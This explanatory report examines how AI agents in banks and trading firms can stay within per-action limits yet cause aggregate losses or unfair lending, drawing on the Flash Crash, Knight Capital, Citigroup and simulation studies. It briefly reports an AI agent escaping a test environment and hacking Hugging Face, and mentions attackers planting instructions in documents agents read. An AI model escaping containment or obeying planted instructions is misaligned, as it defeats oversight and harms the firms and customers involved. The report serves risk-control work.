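# When an AI agent's permitted actions add up to harm: failures, accountability and controls in financial institutions

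## How authority is delegated to AI agents, and why permitted actions can add up to harm

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions, such as paying an invoice, placing a trade or changing a customer's record, and carries them out through tools. Banks, brokers and insurers mostly control agents by limiting what they may do in a single action and checking each action against those limits. An institution can enforce every limit and still suffer a large loss, lend unfairly or disturb a market, because the harm comes from the combined effect of the actions.

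*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as working in a loop. A large language model, an AI model that processes and produces text, generates a plan for the next step of a task. The software around the model turns that plan into an action, such as a database query or an order to an exchange, and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

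Financial institutions can give AI agents limited or broad authority, and *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes the range. In lending, an agent may fetch an applicant's credit data, recommend terms, issue terms that an employee has approved, or approve, refuse and price loans by itself. In anti-money-laundering work, it may gather evidence on a suspicious payment or close the case. In trading, it may propose orders, or execute them and adapt as the market moves.

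It is unclear how far institutions have gone. Han says JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard already deploy multi-agent systems for wealth management and agent-initiated purchases. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, found more caution in mid-2026. Some firms were developing customer-facing agents for narrow, high-volume jobs such as extracting data from documents, but organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites an older survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that also suggests caution. In 2024, 55% of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. Much of the evidence on aggregate failures therefore comes from older trading software, experiments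 and simulations.

### From risk appetite to tool call

Authority over an agent starts with people. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft in June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft makes a firm's board and senior management responsible for aligning the use of AI with the firm's strategy and risk appetite (the amount and kind of loss the firm will accept). Below the board, the FSB wants policies for managing AI risk and clear responsibilities throughout the organisation.

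A hypothetical investment fund illustrates the remaining steps in delegating authority to an agent. The fund holds $100 million, and its board will accept a loss of at most $5 million from any single event. The risk department turns this limit into a policy that allows no more than $2 million in any one company's shares without a portfolio manager's approval. The firm then gives a trading agent the role of buying and selling listed shares for the fund, and names a portfolio manager as the agent's owner. The IT department issues the agent's credentials, a digital key that the order system accepts. The agent can then act by sending a structured request, known as a tool call, to buy $2 million of shares in company A.

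The board set a limit on the loss from an event, but the order system can measure only individual holdings, so it applies a limit to each holding instead. This is a sensible substitute, and it works as long as the holdings do not all fall together.

Real chains are longer. Gong points out that an agent may depend on a model from one supplier, data from another and services from other agents. A firm then has to establish both whether the account that placed the order had permission and whether every economically important step stayed within its mandate.

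### What an agent may do and what it can do

Delegated authority is what an institution has decided an agent may do on its behalf. Technical access is what the agent's credentials let it do, and it is often wider. The fund's order system might accept the agent's key for an order of any size, and for derivatives as well as shares, because the firm issues the same kind of key to every trading desk. This access does not expand the agent's authority. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish between the two and to back written instructions with technical restrictions. They also argue that handing work to an AI system does not reduce a company's legal obligations.

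In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, three researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory draw the same distinction formally (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). They start from the full set of possible decisions, *D*, and remove whatever the institution's rules prohibit, which leaves a smaller set, *D′*. They then keep only what the particular agent may do now, given its role and the risk of the situation, and call what remains the effective decision space.

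In the invented fund, the agent can place a $2 million order in an ordinary listed company unaided because the order is inside the effective decision space. A $3 million order is outside that space but still within *D′*, so it goes to the portfolio manager. An order for shares on the firm's restricted list is outside *D′* and cannot be placed even with approval. The digital key would work for all three orders.

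An agent's access can also grow without anyone deciding to give it more authority. In the final version of its guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warned that an agent's capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If someone connects the fund's agent to a lending platform, its access widens immediately, even though the board has not changed its risk appetite.

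### Failures of another kind

An agent that exceeds its authority is a different problem from one whose permitted actions add up to harm. The FSB's final guidance refers to agents that act "outside intended boundaries", which can lead to unauthorised actions and data breaches. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* gives an example from outside banking, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In such a case, an investigator can identify the step that broke the limit, and tighter credentials might have blocked it.

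A single bad decision is different again. Suppose the fund's agent misreads a company's accounts and buys $2 million of its shares. The agent is allowed to make the purchase, but a competent reviewer can see why it is wrong by looking at that purchase alone. Better testing of the agent would help here.

Outside attackers can cause harm too, for instance by planting false instructions in a document that an agent will process, and the firm needs security controls against them. An attack can also produce aggregate harm, since an attacker who knows the agent's limits can keep every step below them. But aggregate harm can also occur without an attacker, when the agent has obeyed its limits and made no decision that a reviewer would reject.

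### Ten permitted trades

Suppose the fund's agent buys shares in ten companies, $2 million in each. The order system compares each order with the $2 million limit and lets it through. Each order would pass even if the system added it to the fund's existing holding in the same company, because the fund doesn't own any of that company's shares yet.

All ten companies sell most of what they make to one carmaker. The carmaker cancels its contracts, and all ten share prices fall by 40%. The fund could easily bear the $0.8 million loss on any one holding, but the ten losses total $8 million, which exceeds the board's $5 million limit for a single event.

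No trade in this sequence was a mistake on its own. Six holdings would have lost $4.8 million, which is within the board's limit, so the seventh purchase took the fund over it. But the seventh purchase was no different from the first, and if the agent had bought the shares in another order, a different company would have been seventh.

The order system applied a per-action check, which evaluates one proposed action without accounting for what happened before or alongside it. The $8 million is an aggregate harm, meaning one that appears only when many actions, agents or firms are taken together. The general name for this failure is non-compositionality, which means that the whole can break its own rule even when each part follows the rules set for it.

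If no trade exceeds a limit *L* and the agent makes *n* trades, the total can reach *n* × *L*. A per-action check fixes *L* but doesn't limit *n*. To hold the total under some figure *T*, a firm has to keep *n* × *L* below *T*, usually with a total limit, which caps the sum of an agent's or a group's actions over a stated period.

A total limit works only if it adds up the right things. A $50 million cap on all share purchases would have let the ten trades through, because they came to only $20 million. A limit on each industry might also have missed them if the companies were in different industries. The fund needed a limit on its total investment in companies that shared a major customer, but an order system does not normally record who a company's major customers are.

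Computer security researchers have long known that security properties of a system's parts need not carry over to the whole. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes per-action authorisation as the dominant safeguard for agents that run on language models, and presents its weakness as a new form of this problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can combine their capabilities to reach a forbidden result that neither could reach alone. Spera works for an AI company and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, but he concedes that the underlying phenomenon is old.

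De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use a small counterexample to prove that a group of lending agents can pass every local check and still not comply as a whole. They do not claim that every group of agents will fail.

Agents make this old fact more pressing partly because they act quickly, so *n* can grow before a person looks. Reid and colleagues add that a firm can run many copies of an agent from one specification, so a flaw in the specification appears in every copy at once. Ten human traders might also have bought the carmaker's suppliers, but any of them could have decided not to.

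### Six types of non-compositionality

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues divide these failures into six types because different types need different controls. The table's descriptions follow their definitions, and the examples are illustrative.

| Type | What goes wrong | A financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Properties of the parts do not carry over to the total | Each lending agent treats applicants with equal scores equally, but the bank as a whole approves far fewer people with short credit histories |
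| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and their incentives change | Two dealers' pricing agents each find that wide margins pay as long as the other keeps its margins wide, and customers of both pay more |
| Shared environment | Agents never communicate but react to the same signal | Agents on five desks each sell a modest amount when one volatility index rises, and the bank floods a thin market |
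| Cross-agent information | Messages, memory or records carry an effect from one agent to others | A fraud agent puts a mistaken warning in a customer's file, and the lending and card agents both act on it |
| Control-plane | Valid permissions join into a chain that nobody authorised | One agent may add suppliers to a payment list and another may pay anyone on it, so together they can pay a firm that no employee has vetted |
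| Accountability | No component or owner can explain or answer for the joint result | Four agents each handle part of a mortgage application, and no manager can account for the refusal |

Real incidents will often belong in more than one row. The lending example is an outcome failure when judged by its approval rates, and a shared signal may be its cause. The paper describes its own credit simulation this way. The accountability row covers what happens after the harm and can accompany any of the others.

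The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) supports the cross-agent row. It reports that when language models deliberate in sequence, early judgments spread along the chain whether or not they are correct. A later agent can follow its own rules and still pass on the first agent's mistake.

The ten trades fit the table less well because the taxonomy is meant for populations of two or more interacting components, and the fund had one agent acting ten times. The nearest row is the outcome type, if each purchase is treated as a component. Extending the taxonomy this way matters because a single agent can cause aggregate harm through repeated actions.

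The Santander paper is a research proposal. It uses the six types to introduce ARIA, a design for governing groups of agents. The paper tests ARIA in two simulations that use simple decision formulas in place of language models. It states that it does not validate the design in production and is not evidence that Santander runs such systems. The taxonomy is useful for sorting cases, but it does not show how often each type occurs in a real bank.

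### Three questions for every case

Trading losses, loan refusals and runs of small payments look very unlike one another, so the same questions have to be put to each.

*Did the institution authorise each action?* An action is authorised if it falls within the authority the institution delegated to the agent. A working credential proves only that the agent had access. If any action went beyond the delegated authority, the case is at least partly one of an agent exceeding its authority, and better enforcement of the existing limits may be enough.

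Identifying who could have seen the combined effect of the actions means naming a person or control that had the necessary data in time and the power to stop the agent. Sometimes one firm held the data, but in separate departments. When the actions came from several firms, perhaps only an exchange or a supervisor, or nobody at all, could have added them up.

How early a control has to act depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Reversing a ledger entry is often easy, but it may not restore the customer or the market to their earlier position. A bank can reconsider a refused mortgage, for example, but by then the house may have gone to another buyer. A daily report on the total may be enough for errors that a firm can correct the next day, but useless for those it cannot.

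The institution had authorised every purchase the invented fund made. Its risk department could have seen the total if it had recorded the ten companies' main customers. The fund can sell all ten holdings the next morning for 60% of what it paid.

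## Three trading failures, in 2010, 2012 and 2022

The best-documented cases of acceptable orders adding up to harm come from older trading programs that followed fixed rules. Regulators obtained the trading records and published detailed accounts, so outsiders can see which limits the orders complied with and what effect the orders had together.

Only the 2010 Flash Crash comes close to the pattern in the invented fund. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 began with a software fault, and Citigroup's in 2022 with a trader's typing mistake. Both errors grew large because no automatic control stopped the orders when their total became too big.

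### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the sale makes money if the market falls. On 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion in total.

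The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and securities markets. The report does not name the seller, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

At 2:32 p.m., the group started an automated program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute. The program took no account of price or time, so it would keep selling however far the price fell and could finish in minutes if volume was high enough.

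Tying sales to volume can keep a seller to a small part of the trading, which usually limits the effect on the price. The rule relies on high volume being a sign that many people want to buy, but volume also includes trades between firms that buy a contract and sell it on seconds later. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) described how this "hot potato" trading sped up the seller.

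A simplified calculation shows how the program's sales in one minute add to its sales in the next. Suppose other traders exchange *V* contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, including the program's own sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09 × (*V* + *k* × *s*) in the next.

With *V* at 10,000, the program starts by selling 900 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells 1,305 in the next minute and its pace settles at about 1,640 a minute. If each contract changes hands twelve times, sales go from 900 to 1,872 to 2,922 and keep rising. Sales keep rising in this way when each contract changes hands more than about 11.1 times, which is 1 divided by 0.09. The real market was more complicated, but the calculation shows how a program can speed up in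 response to its own sales without breaking its 9% rule.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, while the price fell rapidly. At 2:45:28 buyers' waiting orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

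The fall had already spread to the stock market. Some firms had passed on the selling pressure by buying cheap E-minis and selling the underlying shares at the same time. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from retail customers' orders. By 3:08 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

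### Ordinary behaviour in an extraordinary market

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before it. Among the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but never held much, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. They could trade the seller's contracts quickly among themselves, but they could not hold anywhere near 75,000 of them. Investors willing to hold the contracts for longer had to buy them, and they did so only after the price had dropped.

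The high-frequency traders also behaved much as they had on the previous days. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings moved with the price second by second, and found no significant change in this relationship when prices collapsed. Shortly before the pause, the traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. A supervisor who compared each firm with its own past would probably have found little to object to.

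In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version is more careful and draws no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. The paper is only partly independent of the official report, because the regulators' staff drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

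CME disputed the official account. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were executing. It also said that the market's mood was evident well before the first of these orders. These are fair points about the state of the market, but the percentages have the same weakness as the program's own rule. They compare the sale with all trading, including contracts that firms passed back and forth. The sale was more than 12 times the 6,000 contracts that the intermediaries were willing to hold.

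Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several other explanations:

- Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller never sent orders designed to trade immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not push the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.
- Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. If so, some of the firms that normally buy futures when they become cheap would have stayed away.
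- Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash. Toxicity here means the risk that a firm offering to trade is dealing with someone better informed, and it gives such firms a reason to withdraw.

Most of this is compatible with the official account. A fragile market can explain why the sale did so much damage, and the missing price limit can explain why the program kept selling as the price fell. The dispute is mainly over how much weight to give each factor.

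The fund group had approved the program, and CME said that both the orders and the way the seller entered them were legitimate. The case is a good example of aggregate harm but not a perfect one, because a reviewer could have objected to the lack of a price limit before the program sold any contracts. Still, the reviewer could not have predicted the full effect from the instruction alone, since it depended on how other firms would trade. Trading agents at separate firms might also harm a market by learning to collude or by crowding into the same positions, but the Flash Crash required neither.

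The seller could see its own sales and the total volume, but not how much of that volume came from firms reselling its contracts. CME could see the whole E-mini market and pause it, but its pause did not cover the stock market, where some prices kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

Any useful control had to work within minutes, preferably seconds. The recovery did not help customers whose automatic orders had sold their shares near the bottom, unless an exchange later cancelled the trade.

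### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly 10% of all trading in listed US shares, built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

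Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split each one into smaller "child" orders that it sent to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the function on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

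In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this to the router.

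While processing just 212 parent orders, the faulty code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. The average trade was therefore about 100 shares, an unremarkable size. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

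Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

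### Rule 15c3-5 and the missing total limit

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of loss in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to the SEC's order, it requires controls on individual orders and on their total.

A broker needs controls that block any individual order that falls outside its price or size limits or looks like a duplicate. It also needs controls that prevent orders from exceeding "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate". A credit threshold caps how much a customer can owe or put at risk through the broker, and a capital threshold caps how much the broker itself puts at risk.

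A simple version of such a control adds up the firm's existing exposure *E*, the orders it has sent but not yet completed *O*, and the new order *x*. It lets the new order through only if *E* + *O* + *x* is no more than the threshold *T*. Suppose *T* is $100 million, *E* is $60 million and *O* is $35 million. The control refuses an order for $10 million, even though that is well within the firm's usual order size. If the firm leaves out *O*, the order goes through.

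The rule requires a broker to prevent the entry of orders that would exceed the limit, so the broker has to compare the total with the limit before an order reaches the exchange. A report that shows the excess afterwards does not meet this requirement, even if it is accurate.

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. The firm also had no overall capital threshold linked to a control that could stop orders automatically.

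Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected trades it could not match to a customer's order, and the unwanted positions began to build up there. But Knight had not connected that limit to the router. Its long and short positions eventually totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight relied on a monitoring screen called PMON, which showed positions after trades took place. The screen sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

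Knight was able to set automatic limits, as one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm also had warning of the risk in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

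Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, concluded from the case that brokers should also have controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

Knight is a poor example of harm from authorised actions. It had authorised the router to fill customers' orders, but the router kept trading after those orders were complete. It had no authority to do so, although the exchanges continued to accept its orders. Many of the router's orders were also unlawful, because they were short sales (sales of borrowed shares) and Knight had neither marked them as such nor arranged to borrow the shares.

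The Knight case is much better evidence for limits on totals. A control on the firm's overall exposure could have stopped the router even if nobody had identified the fault in the code. Payment agents also need caps on their totals, because a cap does not depend on anyone knowing why the payments are wrong.

Knight's problem was simpler than the one in the Flash Crash because everyone who needed to act worked for the same firm. Its staff had the data and the power to disconnect the router, but no procedure for deciding when to do so. They also had very little time, since at that morning's average pace Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight could sell the shares later, but only at a loss.

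### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

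The trader checked one field on the screen, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was not working, so the system used a default price of minus 1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million, and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader could not override. Most came from soft blocks, which the trader could and did dismiss all at once without reading them. One soft block should have warned that the whole basket was worth more than $100 million. Because of the missing price data, it showed only a message, at the bottom of the list, that the system could not find the basket's value.

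The hard blocks had reduced the basket to about $196 billion. A final window then displayed that figure and asked the trader to confirm the basket, and the trader clicked "OK".

The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day according to the usual pattern of trading volume. The FCA found that it worked as Citigroup expected. The algorithm had no information that the trader had meant to sell $58 million, so it started executing the orders it had received. The table shows the basket's path through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's rounded figures.

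| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected a few more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

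The main hard block capped each order at $2 billion, which allowed 349 orders to total up to $698 billion. If the trader's mistake had been spread evenly across the basket, each order would have been worth about $1.3 billion and the cap would have blocked none of them. It blocked some orders only because certain companies made up a larger part of the index.

The London desk had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled every order before it reached the trading algorithm.

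The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one, but had not tested how an order would flow through all of them. End-to-end testing could have exposed gaps between the systems' controls.

An earlier incident at the same firm fits the pattern of individually acceptable orders more closely. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit per order. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, and split it into two smaller orders that each met the limit. The first went through in time, but the second missed the close. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price,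 and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

### People who could have stopped the sale

Citigroup had staff who watched for trouble in real time, but the team responsible for the firm's own trades was on leave on 2 May. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. As European markets fell, that desk called other traders and checked news services to find out why. According to the PRA, the monitoring system showed that all the alerts came from a single desk and trader.

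Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31 a.m., about 20 minutes after the sale had stopped, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m., when a separate risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader had expected the opposite position. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

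Citigroup lost $48 million on the $1.4 billion of shares it had already sold. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the sales "coincided" with the fall, which is not the same as saying they caused all of it.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million (Markets Media, *Citi Fined £61.6m for ‘Fat Finger’ Trade*, 2024). The firm had received a 30% discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, said the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

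The case differs from the invented fund's ten trades because Citigroup had not knowingly authorised the sale, and the typing error was a single mistake that anyone could recognise by looking at the total. The cases are similar in what happened after the error, when 291 orders passed checks against hard limits that applied to each company's shares separately. A person did approve the total, but only after the system had shown the warnings about it in a long list, where they were easy to miss.

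A control had to act before the orders reached the market, because cancelling them could not reverse the sales already made. The algorithm had been given about $189 billion to sell over the day, and it worked slowly enough that the trader stopped it with less than 1% sold. A faster algorithm would have left much less time to notice the mistake.

Within two weeks, Citigroup cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, added a $4 billion hard block for the whole basket, and tightened a control that suspends trading in a share after a large price move. Staff had loosened the control's threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

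The basket limit is the more important change, because 349 orders of $250 million each could still add up to about $87 billion. But $4 billion is a high limit for a desk that meant to sell $58 million. It would allow a mistaken basket of $3 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold on 2 May.

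## Credit and fraud decisions that are consistent one by one and unequal in total

Knight and Citigroup lost more the more they traded, so a cap on total trading could have limited the damage. Lending and fraud checks can cause harm that no such cap would catch. A bank may approve as many loans as it planned and still refuse one group far more often than another that is equally creditworthy. Each refusal can look reasonable on its own, and the difference appears only when someone compares the groups' approval rates.

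Researchers have measured differences of this kind in US mortgage lending that used statistical models, not AI agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes two studies from 2022. Fuster and colleagues found that replacing a traditional underwriting model with machine learning widened the differences in credit outcomes between racial and ethnic groups, mainly because the more flexible model captured relationships that a simpler one would miss. Bartlett and colleagues found that algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates than others, although the difference was smaller than at traditional lenders.

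The Santander researchers, like Aldridge and Krawciw, use algebra and invented data to show how a gap can arise even when every decision follows the rules.

### Equal scores, unequal approval rates

In their counterexample, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues assume that two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy. One group has thick credit files, with years of loans and card payments, while the other has thin files, so a lender's estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain.

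Each lending component, which could be an agent or a simple scoring model, computes a conservative score:

score = estimate − (caution × uncertainty)

The estimate is the component's best guess at the applicant's creditworthiness. Uncertainty is larger for thin files, and caution is a number above zero that sets how much the component deducts for it. The full formula also includes a random error that averages zero. The component approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold.

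The local check requires two applicants with the same score in the same context to receive the same decision. Every component always passes, because its decisions depend only on the score and the threshold.

The numbers in this illustration do not come from the paper. Suppose the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, caution is 0.3, and the threshold is 0.4.

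| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Deduction (0.3 × uncertainty) | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| Average score | 0.41 | 0.305 |
| Share of applicants approved | About 52% | About 32% |

With no deduction, the component would approve about 69% of each group. The deduction lowers both approval rates, but it lowers thin-file applicants' scores by more than twice as much as the other group's. If the bank's policy allows a gap in approval rates of at most 5 percentage points, these decisions exceed that limit by about 15 points, even though no check failed.

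The result depends heavily on what the local check compares. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.55. The one with the thick file scores 0.46 and gets the loan, while the one with the thin file scores 0.355 and does not. A check that compared people with equal estimates would flag this pair. The bank would then have to defend the deduction, which it could call prudent because it knows less about the second applicant. The paper's check takes the score as given, so the bank doesn't have to defend the deduction.

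A single component using this formula would produce the same gap, and anyone who calculated that component's approval rates would find it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that fairness failures are not unique to multi-agent systems.

### Two hundred components that grow more cautious

The first of the paper's two simulations runs 200 of these components for 400 steps and is repeated 20 times with different random seeds (starting points for the random numbers). The two groups have the same true creditworthiness, and their uncertainty values are again 0.30 and 0.65. The components start with a caution of about 0.3. A population-wide rule allows the groups' approval rates to differ by at most 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is a simulation setting and not a legal limit.

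With only the local checks in place, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.41, although no component failed its check at any step. The starting gap is smaller than the 20 points in the illustration. Readers cannot recompute the figures from the formula because the paper does not give its approval threshold or the spread of its estimates.

The simulation's settings make the components more cautious over time. Each update changes a component's caution by a random amount that averages 0.012 and is almost never negative. The paper describes these changes as a response to a shared signal about losses on the loan portfolio. Something similar might happen at a bank where every lending model tightened its standards after a bad quarter. But the published settings specify the increases directly, regardless of whether particular borrowers repay.

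The groups' uncertainty differs by 0.35, so the difference between their average scores is 0.35 times the level of caution and grows as caution grows. In the illustration, raising caution from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts approvals to about 40% for thick files and 13% for thin ones, and the gap in approval rates widens from 20 points to 27. At very high levels of caution the gap would shrink again, because the component would approve almost nobody. Raising caution would also reduce the bank's total lending, but the bank might welcome that after a bad quarter.

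The rise from 0.05 to 0.41 therefore results from the design and does not show how large gaps are in real lending. It is more useful as an example of the shared-environment failures in the paper's taxonomy, because one signal makes all the components more cautious.

A second version of the simulation included a population-level monitor, a control that measures the combined pattern of decisions by many agents or models. When the gap exceeds 0.05, the monitor reduces the authority of the top tenth of the components and applies a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

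That is a good result, but the conditions are very favourable because the controller measures the gap directly and without delay. A bank has to estimate the gap from a limited number of decisions. If each group has 100 recent applicants and approval rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap (the typical error from chance alone) is about 7 points, which is more than the limit. With 1,000 applicants in each group it falls to about 2 points, but collecting that many decisions takes time, and the bank may refuse a lot of people in the meantime.

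The bank also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. It can see the length of someone's credit history but may not know their race or ethnicity. And it cannot observe true creditworthiness, especially for people it refused, who never get the chance to repay. The paper leaves delays, unreliable group labels and the cost to the business for later field trials.

### Comparing decisions with what the bank expected

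A monitor for the approval gap works only if someone has already decided which groups to compare. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose a broader indicator, *M*₂, which compares the overall pattern of decisions with the pattern the institution expected:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D*(observed, expected) / log 2

The bank first sorts decisions into categories, such as approve, refuse and refer to an employee. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. To calculate it, take the average *m* of the observed share *p* and the expected share *q* in each category. Then:

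*D* = ½ × Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ × Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

Here Σ is the sum over all the categories, and log is the natural logarithm. *D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they have no category in common. *M*₂ therefore ranges from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match.

Suppose a bank expects to approve 60% of applications, refuse 30% and refer 10%, but approves 50%, refuses 30% and refers 20%. Referrals have doubled, but *M*₂ has dropped by less than 0.02, to about 0.984. The bank would have to learn how much *M*₂ varies in normal times and set its alert threshold accordingly, since waiting for a large drop could mean missing substantial changes in its decisions.

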